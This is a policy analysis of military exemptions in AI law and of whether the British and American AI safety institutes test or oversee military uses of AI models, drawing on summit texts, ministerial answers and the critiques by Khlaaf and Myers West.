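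Two international scientific reviews of AI do not cover military use, and none of the military forums has an equivalent review. REAIM's commission of experts came closest, but its task was to recommend policy. In June 2026, UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security that will combine research with training and dialogue, and it could take on some of the work of a scientific review.

### Military exemptions in law

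The European Union drew a similar line in its AI Act of 2024, which does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers any type of organisation, whether a ministry or a private contractor. The Act's preamble gives two reasons: national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

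The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the ones at the summits. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, it must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product. The Act also places separate duties on developers that offer general-purpose models on the European market. These duties still apply if a developer also sells its model to a defence ministry, although the Act does not cover the military's use of the model. For the most capable models, the duties include testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

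This is a better line than one based on the type of AI, because it separates the product from its use. An army may benefit from safety work that the law requires for civilians. But a developer could keep a version built solely for a defence ministry outside the Act, and that version might behave quite differently from the one European regulators can examine.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes national defence. Researchers who mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions in 2026 left out defence because governments often do not publish their military rules. The omission is understandable in a comparison of laws, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from confirming that military rules exist where civilian law does not apply.

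### The case for separate tracks

Rival powers already take part in other forums that deal with military AI. China and the United States both endorsed REAIM's text on the subject nine months before Bletchley. Both also take part in the CCW, as does Russia, and none of the three blocked the November agreement. This record weakens the argument, made by defenders of the division, that rival powers will attend a summit on civilian AI but not one that examines their armed forces. Bletchley gives the argument some support, since China and the United States both signed a declaration that did not mention the military.

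Limiting a forum to civilian AI does not guarantee agreement either. The United States refused to sign the Paris Statement, which covered only civil uses. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft on the organisation's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The resolution on military AI had passed far more easily a year before. The two votes concerned different questions, and a large majority without the United States or Russia may achieve little. Still, the forum's powers and relations between governments seem to affect agreement more than whether the subject is military.

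The leading military states are most comfortable in forums where they have a veto. According to Just Security, this is why many of them prefer to keep LAWS in the CCW, where one objection can block a decision, and out of the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. A summit declaration is voluntary, so a government that objects can decline to sign it. Adding military use to the agenda might therefore have led to a weaker text or fewer signatures at Bletchley without driving most governments away. Nobody can be sure of this, and in 2023 the hosts had good reason not to risk China's attendance at the first summit of its kind.

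The need for specialists is a stronger argument. At the September meeting Britain said that any future process on LAWS must draw on legal, military and technical expertise, and the group's debate over how to define these weapons shows why. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify a target as well as select and engage it, because a broader definition might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the definition too narrow. Ministers at a two-day summit could not settle a question like that, and they would have little reason to try while a standing group of experts was working on it.

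Military lawyers need the Safety Report's evidence on invented facts and uncorrected mistakes to judge whether an officer really controls a strike that a language model has recommended. Negotiators in separate talks can use that evidence only if someone brings it to them, which is outside the mandates of both the Safety Report and the UN panel.

Armed forces also have their own testing practices, including legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The reviews were designed for weapons and methods of warfare, and a program that summarises intercepted messages may not count as either. Few states are known to carry them out, and those that do seldom publish the results. The United States is not a party to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent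 office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. These practices are a reason for civilian bodies not to duplicate the work, but they are weak evidence that someone has tested a particular model properly.

### Planning tools, absent powers and a wider summit

The best-supported argument on either side is the objection that weapons talks miss planning and intelligence tools. A system that finds targets for a human commander can affect as many lives as an autonomous drone, but the CCW's characterisation excludes it as long as the commander makes the decision. REAIM and the General Assembly do cover such systems, but neither has binding rules for them or any way to check whether armies follow the voluntary ones.

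Differences in membership do less harm than critics suggest, because most of the important military powers belong to several of these forums. The larger problem is that each of the broad forums is missing a different power. REAIM has excluded Russia, and the United States boycotted the exchanges at the UN. Governments can also use the overlap between forums as a reason to wait. Before the November conference, many were reluctant to commit to a new UN process on military AI until they knew what would happen to the LAWS talks.

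The record also clearly shows that the leading powers hold back, but this counts against the alternatives too. States that would not accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva are unlikely to accept limits on their targeting software at an AI summit. In 2024 Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, called for the summits to cover military AI as well. The proposal has little chance of leading to binding limits while the United States and Russia resist them even in a forum where they have a veto.

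A wider summit could contribute more on evidence. The AI companies attend the summits and made commitments about dangerous models at the Seoul meeting in May 2024, whereas the REAIM texts are meant for states to endorse. The summit could ask the companies what they know about how their models perform in planning and intelligence work, and ask the scientists behind the Safety Report to assess the answers. Governments could do this without agreeing on a definition of LAWS or revealing any military operations, and the experts in Geneva could use the results over the next two years.

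## What the national AI safety institutes test, and for whom

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both institutes now work with defence agencies, but this does not mean that they monitor military AI.

That assumption confuses three kinds of work. An institute assesses threats from others when it tests whether a model would help a terrorist group make a nerve agent. It advises defence agencies when it gives them its results or helps them design tests. To oversee the state's own military use, it would have to check what the armed forces do with a model and have some way to object. The public documents describe plenty of threat assessment and some cooperation with defence agencies, but no oversight of military use.

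### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts when a developer gives the institute access to a model, ideally before release. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the tests that follow. Staff put sets of questions to the model, which gives a broad but shallow picture of its knowledge. Specialists then probe the areas that look worrying and try to get past the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. In "human uplift" studies, researchers compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Evaluators also test agents, which are AI systems that can plan and use tools with little supervision.

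In the institute's early work, its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With the security company Trail of Bits, they also divided a cyber attack into tasks and had experts score the models on each. They concluded that a model might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. Nobody compared novices working with and without a model, so the uplift was judged by experts rather than measured.

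The institute gives feedback to the developer and informs policymakers. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and publishes only some of the results. It does not declare any model safe, and the developer alone decides whether to release it.

Scores on microbiology questions and cyber tests do not depend on who will use the model. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A criminal gang and an army's cyber unit could both use that ability. Uplift studies are a partial exception because their results depend on how much the participants already know, though not on whether they work for a government.

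The mandate affects what the staff choose to measure. The British misuse tests concern "bad actors", so they cover help with pathogens, chemicals and hacking. An army that wants a model to rank intelligence reports needs to know how often the model will point to the wrong house, which a misuse test does not measure. The institutes' results are therefore informative about military cyber operations but much less so about targeting.

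The type of AI does not explain this gap. The British institute's definition of advanced AI includes narrow models that could cause harm in specific domains, so it could not have excluded military systems for being narrow AI, as the Safety Report did.

### Britain's institute and the defence laboratory

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four areas for early evaluations: "dual-use capabilities", effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. In the first area, staff would test how far a model could help "malicious actors" with cyber crime, biology, chemistry or acquiring weapons. That term could include a hostile state but is very unlikely to include the British army. The paper also states that the institute is not a regulator.

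At Bletchley, ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". China signed the main Declaration but did not take part in this agreement. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), gives "deployers and users" some responsibility for using frontier AI safely. Taken literally, that includes a defence ministry that rents a model. But the participants did not agree on any way to check how users behave, only on tests of the models.

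On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the announcement ruled out a focus on bias, which the founding paper had listed among the subjects to test.

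In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership to mean that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating the risks of such use, but warned against superficial checks that would approve systems before they were ready. Her reading goes further than the announcement, which does not specify whether the risks come from Britain's enemies or from its own use of AI. The surrounding text discusses chemical weapons, cyber attacks and crime, which suggests that it means risks from enemies and criminals.

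Later statements by ministers support that narrower reading. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the technology minister Kanishka Narayan, says that the defence ministry and three other departments manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those departments decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and the institute's research supports them. The institute thus advises the defence ministry, among other departments, about threats. *Defence* (Pollard, 2025) is a defence minister's reply to a member of Parliament who asked about the cyber security risks of the armed forces' own growing reliance on AI. Neither answer gives the institute any authority over the ministry.

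The UK AI Security Institute says it has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It shares its findings with other British departments, the US government and "national security partners", but does not publish what those partners do with them.

### The American centre and the National Security Agency

The American institute was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department. In November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the founding members, along with civilian bodies such as the National Institutes of Health. By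 May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

TRAINS covers chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and also "conventional military capabilities", which are not on the British list. The phrase could cover both what a model would do for a foreign army and how well it plans an American air strike. The first is more likely, because the taskforce's stated purpose is to maintain American leadership in AI and prevent adversaries from misusing American technology. Testing for that is still threat assessment, although it covers foreign armies as well as gangs. The Pentagon's AI office also promotes the use of AI in the American armed forces, and its staff could apply what they learn on the taskforce to that work.

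In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the US Department of Commerce.

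NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to develop methods and conduct evaluations. This amounts to threat assessment and technical cooperation with the military, and the remit does not include checking how American forces use a model.

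It is unclear how much of this the centre still does. In May 2026 leading American companies agreed to let TRAINS test their models before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but the administration did not disclose the terms. That month the Commerce Department also took down the part of its website describing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume. By November the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),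 an Associated Press story on ABC News. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Meanwhile the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has gained a larger role. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

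The Congressional Research Service says the order directs agencies to assess how models might serve "both defensive and offensive cyber operations". The order mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities", and its other provisions mostly concern defence. Either way, the same test would measure offensive and defensive capabilities, and the agency running it also gathers foreign intelligence. The order therefore lets a military agency influence how the government classifies commercial models, without giving any civilian body a say in military use of them.

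### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

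Security agencies took a leading part in the response. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The New York Times reported that it had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

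Many governments would consider it legitimate to use a weakness in encryption against a foreign target, but not a pathogen. The public accounts describe how the agencies helped to contain the threat, but do not establish whether any government has used the findings or plans to. No safety institute has a published mandate to ask.

### Europe and the international network

The European Union has put the boundary into law by exempting military use from its AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. For Britain and the United States, we have to infer the boundary from what their institutes' mandates include and omit.

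At the Seoul summit, governments committed to building a network of safety institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The EU's AI Office and the British and American institutes are members. The network helps them compare methods, which would be useful if one of them developed a good test for military work. But it cannot give an institute powers over armed forces that the institute's own government has withheld.

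### Whether the institutes should cover military use

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected to this arrangement in an April 2024 Financial Times article, *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*. She called it remarkable that "none of these bodies govern the military use of AI" when its dangers were already visible on battlefields. She pointed to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, and to national security exemptions in American and European rules. She argued that without binding rules for their own forces, the United States and the EU lacked the moral authority to ask other countries for restraint. Schaake is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition also left out military AI.

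Her description of the institutes remains accurate, although the British and American ones have since gained formal links to defence agencies. But they do not "govern" civilian AI either, since neither can stop a release. Only a government or a legislature could supply the binding rules she wants, and much of her article is aimed at them. It is fairer to ask the institutes for evidence, and they have published very little on targeting and planning.

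*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the kind of testing the institutes do could make military AI less safe. Engineers traditionally judge a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting, against a limit on how often it may fail. They verify that it meets its safety specifications and validate that it does its job where people will use it. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a specific aircraft design and have no general test for vehicles. A capability evaluation does not set a limit on failures or specify a setting.

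Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means adopting terms such as "safety case" and changing their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. A military official who hears the term may assume that such an argument exists and approve a system that has passed only general tests.

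Khlaaf and Myers West cite a scale with four levels of reliability, the lowest of which allows a system to fail no more than 10% of the time when someone needs it. Suppose an army uses AI to translate an intercepted call, identify the speaker and estimate how many civilians are nearby, and each step is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps will be right only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the whole chain would fall short of the lowest level even though each step meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West also report that Israeli forces have used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

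Khlaaf and Myers West argue convincingly that a capable model is different from a reliable weapon system, but are less convincing when they claim that safety language has lowered military standards. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to create a framework for evaluating AI models. It chose capability evaluations and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. This shows that the standard was weak, but not that safety language weakened it. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's testing office did not depend on such language. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise the UK AI Security Institute for taking a similar approach, although it has expressly declined to call any model safe. The danger is that a hurried procurement official will ignore that disclaimer.

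The Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. This weakens one defence of the present arrangement, which is that armed forces have their own testing authorities, whose staff have clearance to see the operations.

The institutes also depend on developers to give them models voluntarily. A company with a large defence contract might cooperate less if an institute began to investigate its military customer. The company may not have the version the military uses, because an army can fine-tune a model on secret data and keep the result. Only the defence ministry could let an institute inspect that version.

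Despite these serious obstacles to oversight, an institute could still test the commercial model it already has on invented intelligence reports and send the results to the defence ministry as advice. In the United States this would arguably not require a new mandate, since TRAINS already covers conventional military capabilities.
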